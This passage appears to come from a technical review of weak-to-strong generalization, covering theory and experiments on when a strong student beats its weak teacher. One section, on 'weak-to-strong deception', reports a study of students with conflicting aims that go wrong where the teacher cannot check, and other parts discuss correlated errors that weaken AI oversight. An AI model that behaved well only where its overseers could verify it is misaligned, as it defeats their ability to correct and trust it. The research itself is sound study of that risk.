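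(Gains are in average accuracy on balanced test data.)

The gain usually shrank as the unlabelled data became less like the teacher's labelled data, as the theory predicts. The teacher's labelled data stayed the same as the unlabelled share changed, so a smaller gain means the student itself became less accurate. The last column is surprising because balanced data is the usual recommendation for avoiding spurious correlations.

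There is a simpler explanation for the last column. A teacher trained on imbalanced data probably mislabels minority images more often than majority ones, so replacing majority images with minority ones gives the student more wrong labels. The experiments don't separate this effect from the one in the theorem.

**Retraining on confident examples.** Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy. After the usual training, they keep the fraction of pseudo-labelled examples on which the student is most confident, and train the student again on these. The second round uses the generalised cross-entropy

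penalty = (1 − P^q) / q,

where P is the probability that the student gives to the pseudo-label. As q approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, a pseudo-label to which the student gives a probability of 1% has only about 4% of its usual influence on training, so the student can more easily keep an answer that it is sure of.

Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models and datasets. Relative to the student's earlier accuracy, the average improvement ranged from 4% on BFFHQ to 12% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 21%, and the method outperformed Burns and colleagues' confidence term.

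When the teacher was trained on imbalanced data and the unlabelled data was balanced, the examples the student was most confident about were almost all majority images the teacher had labelled correctly. Selecting these examples therefore removes many wrong labels, but it doesn't provide correct labels for the minority images it discards. It also wouldn't catch mistakes the student makes confidently. The method needs no group labels, but its settings came from a grid search, with validation data taken where necessary from the balanced test set. Someone without true labels would have to choose these settings another way.

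Filtering by the teacher's confidence seems less useful. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the teacher labelled most confidently. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping once 70% to 80% were right.

### Teachers and students that make the same mistakes

A student has little chance of correcting a teacher's mistake that it would have made anyway. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how alike two models are with

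similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For example, suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right. By chance, both are right on 36% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 5%, so chance agreement is 41%. If they agree on 70%, their similarity is 0.49. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

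The study measured the similarity between 12 pairs of teachers and untrained students on 15 of the language tasks used by Burns and colleagues. Students gained more from training when they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. But much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. It shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. The study also can't show that dissimilarity causes the gains, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

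On average, the teachers were right on 79.2% of the questions and the strong ceilings on 86.3%. Both were wrong on 10.8%, compared with the roughly 3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the excess arises because some questions are harder than others, but when both are wrong, the student can't get the right answer from its teacher or from what training on true labels would bring out.

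The same study compared 130 language models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

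*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from other research that did not use the same questions.

These findings don't show that weak-to-strong gains will disappear. The comparison of 130 models grouped them by accuracy, but a weak teacher and a strong student differ in accuracy by design. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of a small teacher's mistakes. Shared errors are more concerning when a capable model supervises one that is only slightly better.

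Using several teachers doesn't solve the problem either. Li and Cai show that disagreement between teachers reveals only the errors they don't share. If the right score for a review is 3 and two teachers give it 5 and 6, we can see that they differ by 1, but not that both are at least 2 too high.

### Would human errors be easier to copy?

Burns and colleagues worry that using small models in place of human supervisors makes students seem less likely to imitate their supervisors than they will be in future. Their student models had learned to predict human writing, not the answers of small language models, so they may have lacked features that made their teachers' mistakes easy to predict. A future model trained on human data will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If people then supervise it, "answer as a person would" may be one of the easiest rules for it to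 learn.

Suppose pre-training gives the student in the review-scoring example a third feature, equal to three times the score a typical rater would give. If the raters are the teacher, a weight of 1/3 on this feature fits every pseudo-label. Early stopping and ridge penalties both favour high-variance features, so they would now help the student learn the raters' mistakes instead of filtering them out.

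Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by putting the teacher's answer in the prompt, and almost none of the student's gain over the teacher remained. This probably exaggerates the danger, because a model that has to predict a person's answer will sometimes get it wrong. People also disagree, and a student trained on labels from many raters can average out some of their individual errors, though not a misconception that most of them share.

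### Students that go wrong where the teacher can't check

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a student with conflicting aims might behave well where its teacher is knowledgeable and badly elsewhere. The paper calls this *weak-to-strong deception*.

In their experiments, the teacher trains the student to recognise which of two replies is harmless. In some runs, the student also gets a conflicting aim, which is either a direct reward for harmful predictions or extra training on which replies are helpful. They look at the questions that a student gets right without the conflicting aim and wrong with it, and define

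deception score = newly wrong answers on questions the strong model knows and the teacher doesn't / all newly wrong answers.

A model "knows" a question if, after training on true labels, it gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75.

The scores were around 0.2 or higher for models from GPT-2 up to the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. The scores rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models, including Mistral-7B, directly on preferences between replies. Training through an intermediate model lowered the scores somewhat, but keeping only the teacher's correct and confident labels did not.

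The deception score measures only where the new errors occur, not whether the student intends to deceive. Part of the result follows from the training objective. In the version that directly rewards harmful predictions, the reward has half the weight of the main objective and applies only when the student already prefers the harmful reply. When the reward applies, the combined objective pulls the student's probability for the right answer towards w/1.5, where w is the teacher's probability for that answer. This is below 0.5 exactly when w is below 0.75, so on the training examples the objective keeps the student at a wrong answer only in those cases. The paper uses the same threshold to define what the teacher doesn't know, so the student can make errors there without detecting its teacher's limits.

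This calculation doesn't cover the runs with helpfulness data or those without teacher probabilities, but a related explanation may apply. Where the teacher is unsure, its labels are less reliable and so do less to counteract a second aim. Keeping only confident labels removes the teacher's influence there altogether, which could explain why the filter didn't help.

Yang and colleagues argue that stronger students are more prone to deception, because in the case they examined the deception score grew faster than the share of questions that only the strong model knew. This faster growth rules out the simplest explanation, that the errors are spread evenly over all questions, but it doesn't establish that the student is exploiting its teacher's ignorance. They found a similar pattern when they looked for such errors without any conflicting aim, but they acknowledge that in that case they can't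 separate deception from the effect of wrong labels.

### Which of these failures do the theories predict?

The theories predict that a student will copy a consistent mistake. In the projection account, the student keeps any error it can express. In the similarity account, if the teacher mislabels a whole neighbourhood of similar examples, there are no correct labels nearby to outweigh the errors. In the early-stopping account, the student learns mistakes that lie in high-variance directions before training stops. *What Makes a Strong Model?* separates the student's error in fitting the labels, which more pseudo-labels can remove, from the error caused by the teacher's missing features, which they can't remove. For classification, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* derives limits on the student from the teacher's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence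 matches how often it is right).

The same theories imply that human errors will be hard to filter out if the student has a prominent feature that represents human judgement. They can't be used to tell whether a given model has such a feature. They also explain why shared mistakes survive training, but not why models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

The existing theorems only partly cover group imbalance. Most assume that the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data come from the same population. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption, but still assume that all of the teacher's errors are due to noise. A theory of a teacher that has learned the wrong rule from imbalanced data would have to combine their analysis with an account of what the teacher's features miss.

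These theories don't cover the results of Yang and colleagues, because the student in that work has a second aim. A linear model with a second objective might well reproduce the pattern of errors where the teacher is unsure. Deliberate deception would be much harder to include, because the students in these theorems only fit labels and have no model of what their teacher can check.

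## Can one tell without true labels whether the student will beat its teacher?

People use weak supervision because they lack true labels, so a theory of when it works is most useful if they can check its conditions without those labels. Most of the conditions proposed so far require true labels to check. The misfit guarantee needs a nearly perfect ceiling, expansion depends on which pseudo-labels are wrong, and Liu and colleagues' condition depends on the minority's share of each dataset. Shin and colleagues' method for detecting overlap inputs needs no true labels, but its estimates are noisy and it doesn't predict the size of the gain.

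### A metric computed from features alone

The most promising results come from Xue and colleagues. Their theorem gives the student's distance from its ceiling as ‖P_student (I − P_teacher) **y**‖² / N, where **y** is the list of true labels. Only **y** is unknown, because the two matrices depend on the models' features, which one can compute by running the models on unlabelled inputs.

To remove **y**, Xue and colleagues assume the worst case. The *operator norm* of a matrix, written ‖·‖op, is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply the length of any list of numbers. So, for large samples,

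distance from ceiling ≤ C × (‖P_student (I − P_teacher)‖op)²,

where C is the average squared label. C is the same for every teacher on a given task, which leaves the norm as the metric. It is low when the teacher's features miss little that the student's features can express.

To calculate P for a real model, they

1. record the model's features on N unlabelled inputs
2. keep only the directions whose variance is at least a fraction α of the largest
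3. compute the inner product of the features for every pair of inputs, and divide by N to get a matrix K
4. set P = K(K + βI)⁻¹, where β stands for everything that keeps the model from fitting its labels exactly.

In their earlier example, the teacher's error was 0.40 and the student's was 0.16. The metric for that example is 0.63 and the bound is 0.40. A second version of the metric, which multiplies by P_student on both sides, gives exactly the student's error, 0.16. The two versions worked about equally well in their experiments.

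They tested the metric by keeping the student fixed and changing the teacher:

| Tasks | Student | Teachers | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Last layer |
| Two sets of moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Last layer |
| Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | All weights |

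On all eight datasets, teachers with a lower metric tended to produce students with a lower error. Xue and colleagues measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They describe the correlations as strong throughout. In the last experiment, the furthest from the theory, the correlation was around 0.6 or higher on every dataset for all the settings of α and β they tried. If the metric and the student's error were jointly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.6 would mean that the metric ranks about seven in ten pairs of teachers correctly.

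The metric also predicted how well the student would do in cases where model size didn't. In the molecular experiments, some small teachers produced better students than teachers twice as wide, probably because the small ones had more pre-training. Among the language models with smaller activations, the metric predicted the student's error well, while neither the number of activations nor the number of principal directions did.

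However, the tests relied partly on true labels. For the language models, Xue and colleagues tuned α and β separately on each dataset and reported the best result, which they could identify only from the students' true errors. They also used activations from throughout the network because last-layer features gave worse results. Someone without true labels couldn't make either choice this way, so the correlation of 0.6 is a better guide than the best result to what they could expect.

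The choice of β can matter a lot. If the student has more principal directions than its teacher, at least one combination of the student's directions is unrelated to everything the teacher can express. Without the shrinkage from β, the metric would be exactly 1 for every such teacher and couldn't distinguish between them.

A bigger limitation is that the metric predicts the student's error, not its gain over the teacher. A teacher whose features cover everything the student can express gets an excellent score and may well produce an excellent student, but the teacher may be just as good itself.

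The metric and the theory of Dong and colleagues also favour different teachers. The metric is low only when the teacher covers the student's directions, while in the theory the student does better when the two models share few directions. The metric is the better guide when the teacher's errors come from features it lacks, and the theory is the better guide when they come from noise in its weights. One can't tell from the features alone which kind of error a teacher makes.

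### The same observations with opposite outcomes

The review-scoring example shows why unlabelled data can't settle the question in general. When the true score was tone, the tone-only student had a gain of 0.25 over a teacher that predicts tone plus half of length. If the true score is instead tone plus half of length, the teacher is perfect and the student's gain is −0.25. The reviews, the pseudo-labels and the trained student are identical in both cases.

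One might reply that in the second case the "strong" model is simply worse than its teacher. Li and Cai construct an example that avoids this objection. Let u, z and v be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can represent u and z but not v. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v, so with unlimited pseudo-labels the student learns 2u + z. The truth is either u/2 + v or its negative:

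| Truth | Teacher is off by | Teacher's error | Student is off by | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 1.5u + z | 3.25 | 1.5u + z − v | 4.25 | −1 |
| −u/2 − v | 2.5u + z + 2v | 11.25 | 2.5u + z + v | 8.25 | 3 |

The strong ceiling has an error of 1 in both worlds, well below the teacher's error, so the strong model is stronger than the teacher. Yet the student does worse than its teacher in one world and better in the other. Li and Cai prove that any procedure without true labels gets the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. This holds even with unlimited unlabelled data and any number of trained students.

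Both models in the example do worse than predicting zero, which would have an error of 1.25, but the example doesn't depend on this. If we add the same large term, one that the student can represent, to the truth and to both models' predictions, every error in the table stays the same and both models do far better than predicting zero.

The missing information is small. Write y for the truth, g for the teacher's prediction and s for the student's. Expanding the squared errors gives

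gain = average of g² − average of s² − 2 × average of y(g − s).

The first two averages need only unlabelled data, and here they are 6 and 5. Only the third depends on the true labels, so unlabelled data can't determine it. It is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so the gain is 6 − 5 − 2 = −1 in the first and 6 − 5 + 2 = 3 in the second.

Li and Cai prove their results for squared error and students that learn linearly from their labels. This restriction limits their positive results more than the impossibility result, because a method that could certify a gain for every kind of model would have to work for these simple models too.

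### Ranking teachers without certifying a gain

The two sets of results are compatible, as an example from Xue and colleagues shows. The teacher predicts 0.6a + 0.49z, where a is the student's only useful feature and z is something the student can't represent. They assumed that the truth was a, which gave a gain of 0.24. If the truth were 0.6a + 0.49z instead, the teacher would be perfect and the gain would be −0.24. The metric is 0.63 in both cases because it depends only on the features.

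An assumption about the ceiling resolves the ambiguity. If the strong model can represent the truth exactly, the truth must be a, and the gain equals the misfit. Knowing a limit on the ceiling's error can also be enough. For a student that projects its teacher's predictions, Li and Cai derive the exact range of possible gains, and in the simplest case it is

misfit ± 2 × √(misfit × largest possible ceiling error).

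A gain is therefore certain if the misfit is more than four times the largest possible ceiling error. In the example with u, z and v, the misfit and the ceiling's error are both 1, so the gain can range from −1 to 3, and the two worlds give these extremes. In Xue and colleagues' example, the misfit is 0.24, so the ceiling's error must be known to be below 0.06 for a gain to be certain.

Unlabelled data can't supply this limit. Experience with similar tasks that have true labels might provide a reasonable guess, but not a guarantee.

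Ranking teachers also requires assumptions. Suppose we know that the student can represent the truth, so that every gain equals its misfit. One teacher leads the tone-only student to a weight of 1 on tone, and another to a weight of 0.8. We know how much each student improves on its own teacher, but not which student is better, because that depends on whether the right weight is closer to 1 or to 0.8. The metric's success on real models suggests that the teachers in those experiments had something in common that made their features useful for ranking them. For example, they had all trained on true labels for the same task. The worst-case labels that the metric allows for may also be rare in practice.

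### What knowing the teacher's training adds

The example with u, z and v assumes nothing about how the teacher was trained. Knowing how it was trained rules out some of the possible truths. If a teacher fits its features to unlimited true labels by least squares, its predictions are the projection of the truth onto those features, so their average square can't exceed the truth's. This rules out both worlds in the example, where the teacher's predictions have an average square of 6 and the truth has an average square of only 1.25.

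The part of the truth that the teacher's features can't express remains unknown, since it has no effect on the teacher's predictions. Li and Cai prove a *leakage law* for this situation, under which the data determine the gain if and only if the student's predictions contain nothing invisible to the teacher's training. For a least-squares teacher, this condition means that the teacher's features can express everything the student predicts.

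With one perfectly trained least-squares teacher and no other information about the truth, the law can rule out a gain but never establish one. Such a teacher already makes the best predictions its features allow, so the student can't be better if those features can also express the student's predictions. To beat the teacher, the student has to predict something that the teacher's features can't express, and the teacher's training provides no information about the truth there.

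Several teachers with different features can reveal more of the truth, because a part of it stays hidden only if all of them miss it. We can compare their students if the hidden part of the student's predictions is the same whichever teacher it learns from. But all this assumes that we know the training rule exactly. Real teachers learn from a limited number of noisy labels, and any error in the assumed rule makes the calculated gain less certain.

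Another approach is to infer each teacher's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, as researchers have long done with human annotators. This normally requires the teachers' errors to be independent. Li and Cai show that the right condition for choosing a teacher is instead that one teacher's errors are uncorrelated with the predictions of a student trained by another. If that holds for at least three teachers, unlabelled data determine everything needed to choose between them except one common scale factor, which a few true labels can supply. The students' gains over their teachers remain unknown. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the condition may be hard to meet.

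### How many true labels are enough?

A small number of true labels can be enough to estimate the gain, because it depends on only one unknown average. In the example with u, z and v, a single noise-free label distinguishes the two worlds. The teacher and student differ by v, and the true label times v is always positive in the first world and always negative in the second.

The number of labels needed grows with the noise and with the inverse square of the gain. Suppose y(g − s) has a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated gain then has a standard error of 1/√n, so a gain of 0.1 is two standard errors above zero with 400 true labels. A gain of 0.05 would need 1,600. This is much like the usual approach of testing the teacher and the student on the same labelled examples.

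For yes-or-no questions, only the inputs on which the two models disagree matter, because exactly one of them is right on each. If they disagree on 25% of inputs and the student is right on 60% of those, the student's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher than the teacher's. With true labels for about 100 randomly chosen disagreements, 60% would be two standard errors above an even split.

Checking many teachers at once needn't take many more true labels than checking a few. In simulations by Li and Cai, when all the teachers differed from their students in the same way, it took about 100 to 110 true labels to get every sign right 90% of the time, whether there were 2 teachers or 256. When the differences were unrelated, it took 175 labels for 2 teachers and 749 for 256.

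However, labelling a random sample can miss rare kinds of input. If two teachers differ mainly on sarcastic reviews, and these make up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 reviews has a 37% chance of including none of them. More unlabelled data can't make up for the missing labels. Labelling the inputs on which the models disagree would work better.

### Choosing among several teachers

The most accurate teacher isn't always the best one for a given student. Suppose a review's true score is its tone, and the student's only feature is tone. One teacher gives tone a weight of 0.8 and ignores length. Tone is always 3 or −3, so this teacher is off by 0.6 on every review and its squared error is 0.36. Another teacher gives tone the correct weight of 1 but also gives length a weight of 1, so its squared error is 1. The student copies all of the first teacher's error but none of the second's,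 so the less accurate teacher produces a perfect student.

The usual way of averaging the teachers, which picks the weights that minimise the mixture's own error, doesn't solve the problem. It gives the first teacher 74% of the weight, and the resulting student has an error of 0.19. Li and Cai prove that the student's excess error over the strong ceiling can be arbitrarily many times larger with this weighting than with the best mixture. This is because the weighting can nearly discard a teacher whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

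Choosing the teacher with the largest gain can be just as misleading. Li and Cai's example has a second teacher, which predicts −2u + z − v. If the truth is u/2 + v, the results are:

| Source of the pseudo-labels | Error of the pseudo-labels | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| Equal mixture | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 5/8 teacher 1, 3/8 teacher 2 | 1.56 | 2.00 | −0.44 |

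(The errors in the last two rows are calculated from the definitions in the paper.)

Teacher 2 produces the largest gain and the worst student, because a very bad teacher is easy to improve on. The last mixture produces the best student, although that student does slightly worse than the mixture itself. If the truth is −u/2 − v instead, the two teachers' results swap, and the best weights become 3/8 and 5/8. Without true labels, the safest choice is the equal mixture, whose student has an error 0.25 above the best in either case. No other method can guarantee a smaller excess on average.

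With n true labels, the expected cost of choosing the weights imperfectly is at most about

noise variance × (number of teachers − 1) / n.

With five teachers, a noise variance of 1 and 400 true labels, this comes to 0.01. The size of the student's feature set doesn't affect the figure, because the labels are used only to estimate four weights. Knowing how the teachers were trained can reduce the figure further.

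One could also use the 400 labels to train the strong model directly. If the task effectively depends on 1,000 of the student's directions, 400 labels are far too few for that, and the teachers are valuable. But more labels can't remove the errors that every mixture of teachers passes on. If the best mixture's error is 0.1 above the strong ceiling's, Li and Cai's formulas imply that choosing among teachers stops being better than direct training at around 10,000 true labels.

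No one knows how often a teacher's accuracy is misleading in practice. In a synthetic test by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some. Accuracy was therefore informative in both cases.
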